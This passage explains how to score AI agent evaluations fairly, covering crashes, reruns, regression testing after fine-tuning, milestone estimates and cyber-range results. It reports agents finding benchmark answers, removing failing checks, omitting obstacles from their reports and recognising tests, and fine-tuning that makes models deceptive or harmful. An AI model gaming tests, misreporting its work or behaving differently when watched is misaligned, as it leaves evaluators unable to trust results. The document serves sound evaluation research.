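Without reruns, the evaluator can be certain only that the agent would have passed between 60% and 70% of the tasks. Leaving out the crashes gives the right answer only if the agent would have passed two-thirds of the crashed tasks, the same share as the others. This is plausible if a power cut stopped 10 runs at random.

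But hard tasks may crash more often, because they take longer and use more memory. If the agent would have passed only two of the 10, its true score is 62%, and leaving out the crashes overstates it by nearly 5 points. Anthropic's results under the strictest limit suggest this is a realistic worry. Even at the 5.8% error rate it measured, leaving out the crashes would raise a score of 60% to 63.7%. Anthropic notes that the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

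Counting every crash as a failure avoids inflating the agent's score, but it can make comparisons between models unfair. Evaluators usually reach a model through an online service, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability in these services as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. If two models would each pass two-thirds of the tasks, but random service faults stop 10% of one model's runs and 1% of the other's, they will score 60% and 66%.

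Rerunning the crashed tasks is usually better than either. If five of the 10 then pass, three fail and two crash again, the range narrows from 60–70% to 65–67%. But as the memory example shows, rerunning is fair only if the agent did not cause the crashes.

### Looking for excuses only among the failures

A run can finish normally and still be faulty, for example because an instruction was ambiguous or a file was missing. Evaluators tend to discover such faults when they read the transcript to see why the agent failed.

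Excluding the 10 that crashed, there were 90 runs, of which 60 passed. If 10% of these 90 had a test fault unrelated to the result, six of the passes and three of the failures were faulty. An evaluator who reads only the failures repeats the three faulty ones. At the agent's usual success rate, two of them now pass, and the total rises to 62. An evaluator who reads all 90 runs repeats all nine faulty ones. Six of them pass, replacing the six discarded passes, and the total stays at 60.

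The first evaluator was honest about each of the three runs but still inflated the score. When only failures can be repeated, a rerun either turns a failure into a pass or changes nothing, so reruns can raise the score but not lower it.

In some tests, faults that help an agent may matter as much as those that hurt it. The International Network warns that models sometimes find benchmark answers online, remove the checks they are failing, or come across a solution file left in the test environment. All of these produce passes, so an evaluator who reads only failed transcripts will miss them.

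The same bias can affect a whole evaluation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent attempts at a set of programming tasks. The score from a single benchmark run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. An evaluator who attributes a disappointing score to server problems and starts again may gain several points without any change in the model.

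### What a defensible rule contains

The evaluator should list the acceptable causes before the test begins, as the welding specification does, and treat any failure without a listed cause as valid. No list will cover everything, so the evaluator also needs a way to rule on unexpected causes. The "no test" procedure is a good model, because the people who rule on the excuse don't benefit from it. If nobody independent is available, a reviewer can at least judge the cause of a fault without knowing whether the run passed.

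Passes need the same inspection as failures. FDA has a similar rule for instruments that measure a reference solution at intervals to check for drift. If the reference readings go wrong, the laboratory should discard all data from the suspect period, whatever the results. Terminal-Bench does something similar when its maintainers change the benchmark. If they change the tasks or the agent's resources, everyone must rerun. If they change only the scoring, they regrade existing runs, and if they change only the documentation, the old results stand. Reading every transcript may be too much work, but an evaluator can read a random sample of passes or use software to scan all of them for the faults found among the failures. Passes don't need this inspection if the fault can only cause failures, as with a poor contact in a chip socket, but the evaluator should have evidence that the fault can't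 also cause passes.

The evaluator should set a limit on retries in advance and should not raise it after seeing the results. One or two retries are probably enough for a brief network fault. If a task keeps crashing, the task or the agent is likely the cause, and further retries will only hide the problem.

Finally, the report should include every attempt. For the 100 tasks, it would show 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 crashes at the first attempt, then five passes, three failures and two crashes among the retries, with the cause of each crash where known. Readers can then calculate the score under whichever rule they prefer. If the evaluator has to choose one number, the two unexplained crashes should count against the claim that the test is meant to support. A developer claiming that an agent is reliable should count them as failures and report 65%, while one claiming that a model is too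 weak to be dangerous should count them as passes and report 67%.

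## Whether a repair leaves earlier results standing

After engineers repair a system that had a valid failure at step 7, its passes on steps 1 to 6 count only if the repair could not have changed how the system performs on those steps. Satellite engineers judge this by how much hardware a technician disturbed, and statisticians assign it a probability. Software engineers can sometimes prove it, because a computer can record exactly which parts of a program each test used.

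### Proving that a test never reached the change

The classic method dates from 1997, when Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, showed how to pick out the old tests that run changed code. Their tool draws a control flow graph of the program before and after the change. Each graph has a point for every statement and an arrow for every possible route from one statement to the next. The tool then:

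- looks up which arrows each test followed when it ran on the old program;
- walks through both graphs together and marks each arrow that leads to a changed statement;
- selects every test that followed a marked arrow.

A test that followed none of the marked arrows would run the same statements in the same order in the new program, so it would give the same output. Rothermel and Harrold use this to prove that, under certain conditions, their selection is "safe", meaning it includes every existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. A safe selection can still miss a fault that no existing test would have found.

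Suppose the ten-step test exercises an accounting program, and the repair changes the function that rounds amounts to the nearest penny. The records show that only steps 3 and 7 of the first seven used this function. The engineers need to rerun those two steps and run steps 8 to 10, which have not run yet. But if step 4 uses figures from step 3 and the repair changes those figures, step 4's earlier pass no longer counts. The proof applies to tests that each start from the same known state.

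It also depends on three conditions. First, the old program's answers on the tests it passed must have been right, and must still be right under the current requirements. Second, everything except the code must stay the same, including inputs, settings and software libraries. Third, and most important, the program must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same run. If the result depends on the clock, or on which of two processes finishes first, a test might avoid the changed code in one run and execute it in the next. Ordinary software often fails to meet this third condition. *AgentAssay* cites research in which "flaky" tests, which pass or fail without any change to the code, caused 2–16% of test failures in large projects.

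The savings vary widely. In an early trial on 31 versions of the KornShell, a command program for Unix computers, a similar tool selected every test for 80% of the versions. There were only 16 tests, and many of them used every component. Rothermel and Harrold's tool did much better on a program of about 50,000 lines, where it skipped around 95% of the tests. On a large program, more precise analysis takes longer, and it can take more time than running the tests it skips.

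Large companies sometimes give up safety in this strict sense. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica et al., 2019) describes a statistical model, trained at Facebook on past code changes, that predicts which tests a new change will break. Using it halved the cost of testing compared with running every test that depended on the changed code. It still caught more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one of them is enough to expose it. Up to one in 1,000 faulty changes would still get through. A social network can accept that if it runs the remaining tests later, but the maker of a reactor's shutdown software probably could not.

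### Rules that scale with the danger

Part 3 of the safety standard IEC 61508, which covers software, requires the team to analyse the impact of any change that affects safety, go back to the earliest stage of development that the change touches, and redo the work from there. The 2010 edition recommends more retesting at the higher of the standard's four safety integrity levels. A system at level 1 may fail dangerously on up to one demand in 10, and a system at level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000.

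| Work after a change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyse the impact | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Recheck the changed module | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Recheck the affected modules | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Run regression tests on the system | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
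| Revalidate the complete system | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify doing so. But the standard lists the last two rows as alternatives, so even at level 4 a team may be able to choose regression tests over full revalidation. The sliding scale makes sense because an error in the impact analysis does more harm when the system is dangerous, even though it is no more likely.

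The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, separates minor changes from major ones. The developer writes a report on each change and its effect on the evidence behind the certificate. If the certifying body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without another laboratory evaluation. A major change, such as one that alters the product's security claims, requires another evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. An extended certificate provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation.

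Both schemes rely on someone being able to trace what a change affects.

### Why the proof fails for AI models

A language model computes every answer from the same set of numbers, its weights. Fine-tuning, the usual way to repair a model's behaviour, adjusts those weights by training the model further on selected examples. Some methods train only a small add-on, but the model then uses that add-on for every answer. Some models use only part of their weights for each word, but that part varies with the input, and the rest of the network is still shared. Rothermel and Harrold's rule would therefore select every test for rerunning after almost any fine-tuning.

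Repairs outside the weights are easier to trace. If engineers fix an AI agent's calendar tool, they can check the logs to see which tasks used it. But an agent that ignored the calendar in 20 runs of a task might open it in the next. By the formula for trials without failure, 20 such runs cannot rule out that the agent opens the calendar in up to 14% of runs. The old results are safe only if the software prevents the agent from calling the tool on that task. A change to the agent's standing instructions affects every run, because the model reads them each time.

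Shared weights make side effects possible, but they don't show how common or large the effects are. That takes experiments.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

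*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect, so the content of the examples caused it, not fine-tuning itself. Inside the model, the team found patterns of activity linked to toxic or sarcastic characters. Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen the ones who would give bad advice and who also behave badly on other subjects.

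Rates of misaligned answers were also high in later experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models, which gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside their training subjects. The rate was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

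shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a model that deceives on 50% of prompts before training and 71% afterwards has a shift of 0.42. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
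| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B is the most worrying case for a targeted rerun. Its shift was 0.425 for deception but no more than 0.066 for any of the other seven behaviours, so an evaluator who left out deception would have concluded that very little had changed. Betley's eight questions, which most researchers use, can also miss a change. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

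Some of these shifts may reflect lost ability, since wrong answers can look like deception and Ministral-3-14B also dropped almost 7 points on general capability tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Still, training on good answers to the same prompts produced shifts near zero, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the results.

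Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards, which matters because most repairs do not use deliberately bad examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary question-and-answer training raised the success rate of harmful requests to one model by 53 percentage points, while the model's score on a reasoning test fell by only 5. A team that checked only the reasoning score would have missed most of the damage.

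The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on and found that one family became safer and three became less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), medical training made one model worse on every safety measure. Its biased judgments, for instance, rose from 6 to 13 of 40 pairs of cases, although a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

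### Evidence that the effects are fragile

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in Domingues and colleagues' experiment. They suggest its unusual design may be the reason, since their training add-on reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, another training method might still change the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it very sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, but this was mostly because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the model could still go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Measurement is another weak point. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent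 answers to safety questions, that automated graders are unreliable on such answers, and that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark or the grader.

These results are a good reason to doubt any particular rate, but they don't help an evaluator who wants to keep old passes. An effect that depends on the length of the examples is even harder to predict from a description of the repair.

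Engineers might eventually be able to do something like an impact analysis on a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Evaluators might use such predictions to decide which tests to run first, but the predictions are far from proof that they can skip the rest.

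### Repairs that worked and what they changed

The experiments so far mostly show training that damaged a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied repairs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods to fix ten failures, one at a time, in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

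This is the best evidence that a repair can stay narrow, but in their main experiments Chen and colleagues checked for side effects only on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient. On a 200-question test with a 70% score, each interval would extend about 6 points either way, so a 12-point drop could pass. They acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

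Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. Their agents therefore had to address all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The team rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. Some of the 50 or so attempts failed because of side effects. The winning method scored 65% on a broad alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. Narrow repairs are possible, but this team found them by testing everything it cared about after each attempt and discarding the attempts that failed.

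A repair can also have broad effects that are mostly good. After Wang and colleagues gave about 120 examples of secure code to the model they had trained on insecure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Good health advice, which had nothing to do with programming, lowered the score to 0.5%. However, some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original levels. Although its misalignment had almost gone, the model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one given secure code.

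*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rerun can miss such a leftover. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models did well on the standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same result. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time when the instructions resembled the coding examples.

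Passing the standard questions again is therefore weak evidence that this kind of repair worked, because the model would probably pass even if it hadn't. Evaluators should also use prompts that resemble whatever caused the failure and prompts that resemble the examples in the repair. They could easily leave these out if the standard test has always been enough before.

### The GPT-6.2 update

Commercial updates change many things at once. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

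If OpenAI had carried over the old results, it would have been roughly right on most tests and wrong on those two. Probably no one could have picked out the two in advance. The omissions also matter for testing itself, because an agent that doesn't report a missing file can make a faulty run look normal.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Because this repair changed the product and left the model as it was, it supports a claim about GPT-6.2 in Codex but not about the same model in another company's software. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Equal scores are therefore weaker evidence that the models behave the same way in use, since the newer model may have been better at recognising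 the test.

### What regulators and developers require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, a company must assess the risks before release. It must update the assessment if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do.

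The code also lets a company rely partly on an earlier model it has already assessed, if it can show that the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The risks must not be materially different, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. The company can then skip some duties, such as bringing in independent evaluators. The last condition is weak because it covers only known differences, and a side effect like Gemma-4's shift in deception stays unknown until someone tests for it.

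Developers' own rules tend to depend on how much more capable a model has become. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every major new model, but incremental updates only if their abilities increase unexpectedly. It also requires a new assessment if a change in how people can use a model means the old reports no longer apply. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0, from February 2026, added regular risk reports every three to six months.

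Capability thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, because a model that has not become more capable is unlikely to have acquired such an ability. They are a poor guide to when to repeat tests of behaviour. The audio model, for example, became slightly less capable but far more willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers can test behaviour more often than these policies require, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2.

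FDA has a different system for medical devices that contain AI. Under its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. Suppose a manufacturer makes software that reads chest X-rays and expects to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Its plan must describe the change, the data and tests it will use, the results the new version must achieve, and the risks, including how one change might affect another. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the retrained software without a new application only if it achieves those results.

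This lets the manufacturer keep its permission to sell the device, but the retrained software still has to pass its tests. It also sets the pass marks before anyone has seen the results.

The same distinction is useful for AI models in general. After a change to the weights, the old scores still serve as a baseline, but they are not results for the new version. A developer who wants to rely on an old score needs new evidence that the changed model performs about as well on that test. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing safety problems in fine-tuned models, uses several benchmarks to gather this evidence, because fine-tuning can affect even models from the same family differently.

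The developer should set the largest drop in pass rate it could accept and show that the real drop is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, since a very small test will seldom find one. Ruling out a 5-point drop from a 90% pass rate takes about 600 trials of each version, if the developer wants 95% confidence and a nine-in-ten chance of success when nothing has changed. If an agent takes an hour over each task, that is about 600 hours of running time per version.

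### Cheaper regression tests for agents

The *AgentAssay* framework is designed to reduce this cost. *AgentAssay* estimates that running each of 50 tasks 100 times, at $5 to $15 a trial, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every update. Its most reliable saving comes from Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

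Suppose an agent should pass 90% of the time and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 80%. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, and each failure doubles it (0.2/0.1). The agent fails the test if the score reaches 18 and passes if it falls to about 0.105. With these limits, an agent that still passes 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing the test, and one that has dropped to 80% has about a 10% chance of passing it.

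With a sequential test, an agent that makes no mistakes passes after 20 trials, while a fixed-length test needs about 109. *AgentAssay* puts the sequential test's average at 52 trials for an unchanged agent and 34 for one that has got worse, although its formula gives about 54 for both. In its experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100.

The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent's pass rate stays constant. A service that reuses stored answers would break the first assumption, and a model update halfway through the test would break the second. *AgentAssay* recommends varying the settings between trials, randomising their order and finishing the test quickly.

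It also lets the evaluator use results from before the change, by starting the new version's score where the old version's trials would have left it. The guarantee then holds only if the pass rate has moved by no more than half the drop the test is meant to detect, which is 5 points in this example. But the evaluator is trying to find out whether the pass rate has moved. The head start can also be far too large. If the old version passed all of its last 20 trials, the new version's score would start at 0.095, already below the passing mark, and it would pass without running a single trial.

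A different technique measures how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. The software reduces each run to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, whether any step produced an error and what the run cost. It then tests whether the averages for the old and new versions differ. *AgentAssay* reports that this detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while comparing pass rates detected none.

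That comparison makes pass rates look less useful than they are. The agents in the experiment passed every trial, so there was no fall to detect. The changes may have been harmless, or even improvements, such as using fewer steps. A model could also start to lie without much change in any of the 14 numbers. A difference in these numbers is a good reason to read the transcripts, but the evaluator still has to decide whether anything went wrong.

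*AgentAssay* reports its largest saving, 100%, from analysing recordings of earlier runs without running anything new. Such recordings can show which tools the tests covered or that the agent once broke a rule, but not what a new version will do. *AgentAssay* states that comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one. Stored runs of the old version can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new trials. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents, which would show how often the cheaper methods catch a real decline, were still in preparation.

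## What success from the middle of a task shows about the whole

Suppose the ten-step test is a task for an AI agent, which passes steps 1 to 6 and fails at step 7. Without repairing anything, the evaluator restores the state from the end of step 6 and runs the agent again from there, and this time it finishes. The agent has shown that it can do steps 7 to 10, but it needed a second try that it might not get in real use.

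### The product rule

The probability of finishing a staged task is a product. Each factor is the chance of passing one stage, given that the agent has passed all the stages before it:

P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage 10 | stages 1 to 9)

Runs that start at step 7 estimate only the pass rates for the last four steps. If the steps are independent and the agent passes each one 90% of the time, about 66% of these runs will finish (0.9^4). The agent reaches step 7 only 53% of the time (0.9^6), so its success rate for the whole task is 35%. Another agent might reach step 7 only 10% of the time but perform just as well from there. It would finish the whole task less than 7% of the time, but reruns from step 7 would give a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 between the two agents, however many were done.

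Retries change the answer a great deal, even when the agent's ability stays the same.

| What the evaluator allows | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt with no retries | 35% |
| A second attempt at the whole task | 58% |
| One retry in total, from whichever step fails | 70% |
| One retry at every step | 90% |

In the last row, the agent fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so it completes all ten steps about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The 35% figure is the success rate of an agent working alone, while 90% is the success rate of a larger system that notices each failure at once, restores the earlier state and lets the agent try again. A company could build such a system, for example by running automatic checks on each piece of code an agent writes, and then 90% would be the right figure to quote. Quoting it for the agent alone would be misleading,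 because without retries the agent fails the task about two times in three.

METR's review of capability metrics takes a similar view, treating the selection of the best of several attempts as part of how the evaluator runs the agent. It cites the extreme example of AlphaCode, an AI system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

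The 90% figure also depends on each retry being independent of the first attempt. Suppose that half of the failures at each step happen because the agent lacks knowledge it needs, so a retry always fails too. One retry per step then raises the success rate from 35% to only 58%.

### How engineers estimate rare failures

Engineers have long restarted simulations from the middle to estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe directly. If a building has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, estimating that chance with a typical error of 10% takes about a million simulations, according to Zuev's *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015). Each simulation may be slow. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck proposed a method that needs fewer simulations in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). The idea behind it, called splitting, goes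 back to work on neutron physics in 1951.

For a building that fails if its roof moves too far in an earthquake, subset simulation could work like this:

- simulate 1,000 random earthquakes and record how far the roof moves in each;
- keep the worst 100 and set a threshold that all of them exceed;
- make small random changes to those 100 earthquakes, rejecting any change that brings the movement back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 cases again;
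- repeat with a higher threshold each time, until at least a tenth of the cases are real failures.

Each round contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate, and the last factor is the share of final cases that fail. In one of Zuev's examples, the true probability was one in ten billion. Nine rounds and a final share of 15.8% gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion from 9,100 simulations. The same number of ordinary simulations would almost certainly have produced no failures.

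The multiplication is valid only if failure requires passing every threshold. The building always meets this condition, since a roof that moves 50 cm must also have moved 30 cm.

The restarts must also begin from a fair sample of the states that the system would reach on its own. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* that the original method meets this condition because each round starts from the survivors of the last one. Rerunning only an agent's failures violates the condition. Suppose half of an agent's runs leave step 6 with good notes and pass step 7 90% of the time, while the other half leave with poor notes and pass 10% of the time. The true pass rate at step 7 is 50%. But nine-tenths of the runs that fail there have poor notes, so if the evaluator reruns only those failures from the end of step 6, 18% will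 pass.

*Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the statistical software library OpenTURNS, notes that even a correct subset simulation gives a slightly biased estimate in finite samples, because the factors are correlated. This bias disappears as the sample grows. The method also does not find the true failure probability in some known counterexamples, so it helps to understand how the system might fail before choosing the thresholds.

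### Milestones for AI agents

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar idea to test AI agents for dangerous abilities. An evaluator may care about a task that an agent completes once in 1,000 attempts, but can't run thousands of attempts. The team's milestone method divides the task into subtasks, estimates the success rate of each one separately and multiplies the rates.

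Suppose a task has two stages and an agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. Only about ten of those runs will reach the second stage. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, the typical error in the estimated success rate for the whole task falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4.

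Phuong's team started the second stage from a "golden" solution, in which a human had written the earlier steps. This can show what the agent does after perfect preparation, but the agent's own preparation may be worse, or just different. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) started each attempt from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. They also tracked how many messages the agent had left, so that a restart did not give it extra ones.

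Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as searching a series of folders for puzzles or analysing a table of food sales. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. For each task they ran 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. They scored the complete attempts under two rules: a strict one, which required the agent to submit the right answer for every milestone in order, and one that counted only the final answer.

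| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone in order | Final answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Program editing | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The estimates worked well under the strict rule, with only one of the ten true rates falling outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, seven fell outside, and all ten estimates were too low. Two of the seven missed by less than 2 points. Chance could explain those two misses, but not the larger ones, because a "true" rate based on 100 attempts is uncertain by several points.

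The estimates were too low because an agent can succeed without passing every milestone in order. It might do the subtasks in a different order, skip one, or recover later from a wrong intermediate answer. On the freon task, 58 of the 100 attempts passed every milestone in order, and another 33 reached the right final answer some other way. Multiplying the milestone rates estimates how often the first kind of success happens and leaves out the second. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, so the underestimate could be larger on a task like debugging a large program, where there are many sensible places to start.

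An estimate that is too low can safely support a claim that an agent is reliable, but not a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The same is true when evaluators count crashes as failures.

### Why an obvious step counts as a coin flip

If an agent couldn't pass a milestone at all, Phuong's team used a second method, expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent produces N possible actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert then chooses the first one that would make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received.

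The method turns this help into a probability. If the expert picks the action in position i, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

This gives 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The weights add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as an advance guess about which position the expert will choose.

The factor for each step should be the probability that the agent would have made progress without the expert. If all 16 actions on a list would make progress, the agent would almost certainly have done so, and the factor should be close to 1. If 12 of the 16 would, it should be about three-quarters. The method instead uses 1/2 in both cases, provided the first action is a good one, so its estimate for ten obvious steps in a row would be about 0.1%.

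The expert method's estimate was far too low on the repeated doubling task, in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what the formula gives for eight first choices in a row (1/2^8). Across the ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between the expert estimates and the true rates. They had also left failed expert runs out of the averages, which should have pushed the estimates up.

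No simple conversion can fix this. Adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate without changing the agent's real chance of success. An easy task with enough trivial steps would end up with the same score as a hard one. The method is still useful for finding out whether an agent can do something rare with a little guidance, but not how often the agent would do it alone.

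### Cyberattacks scored by steps

Evaluators in 2026 often give agents long tasks and report how far the agents get. The best-known examples are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent attacks. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. These results all come from sets of ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
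| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| The most capable American models by July 2026 | 28.5 of 32 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

UK AISI published the Mythos Preview result in April 2026. The other two rows come from a joint assessment with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 53% of the steps on average but only 10% of the attacks. An average step count is useful for comparing models that rarely finish, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or how much their attempts varied. Because one of Kimi K3's attempts reached step 32, the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps.

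Even the complete attacks start partway through a real one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that agents in these ranges begin with initial access to the network. If an agent could get that access by itself only one time in ten, a 60% success rate on the range would mean a success rate of about 6% for attacks starting outside the network.

A mistake in a test's setup can change where the task starts. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved "Zero Energy", a later cyber range with stronger defences and no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. But a mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened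 cyber range*, 2026).

The runs are still strong evidence about the later stages. By the formula for trials without failure, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a success rate below 78% at 95% confidence. The runs don't show how often the models would have got past the outer systems. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

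Sometimes the only way to learn about a later stage is to start a run in the middle of the task. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete a second UK AISI range, which ends with an attack on industrial control equipment. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the equipment, so its failure was not evidence about that stage. Starting some runs next to the equipment would have tested that stage directly. A single success from there would show that the model could complete the last stage at least sometimes, which matters if a human attacker might do the rest. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the whole range in three of ten attempts.

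### Measuring the factors without restarts

An evaluator with enough complete runs can calculate each factor without restarting anything. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks, each with three machines to break into, one behind another. They gave each model one attempt per network, limited to an hour and 300 turns. They told the models which weaknesses to look for but not how to exploit them. The team reran attempts when the infrastructure failed, but counted refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures.

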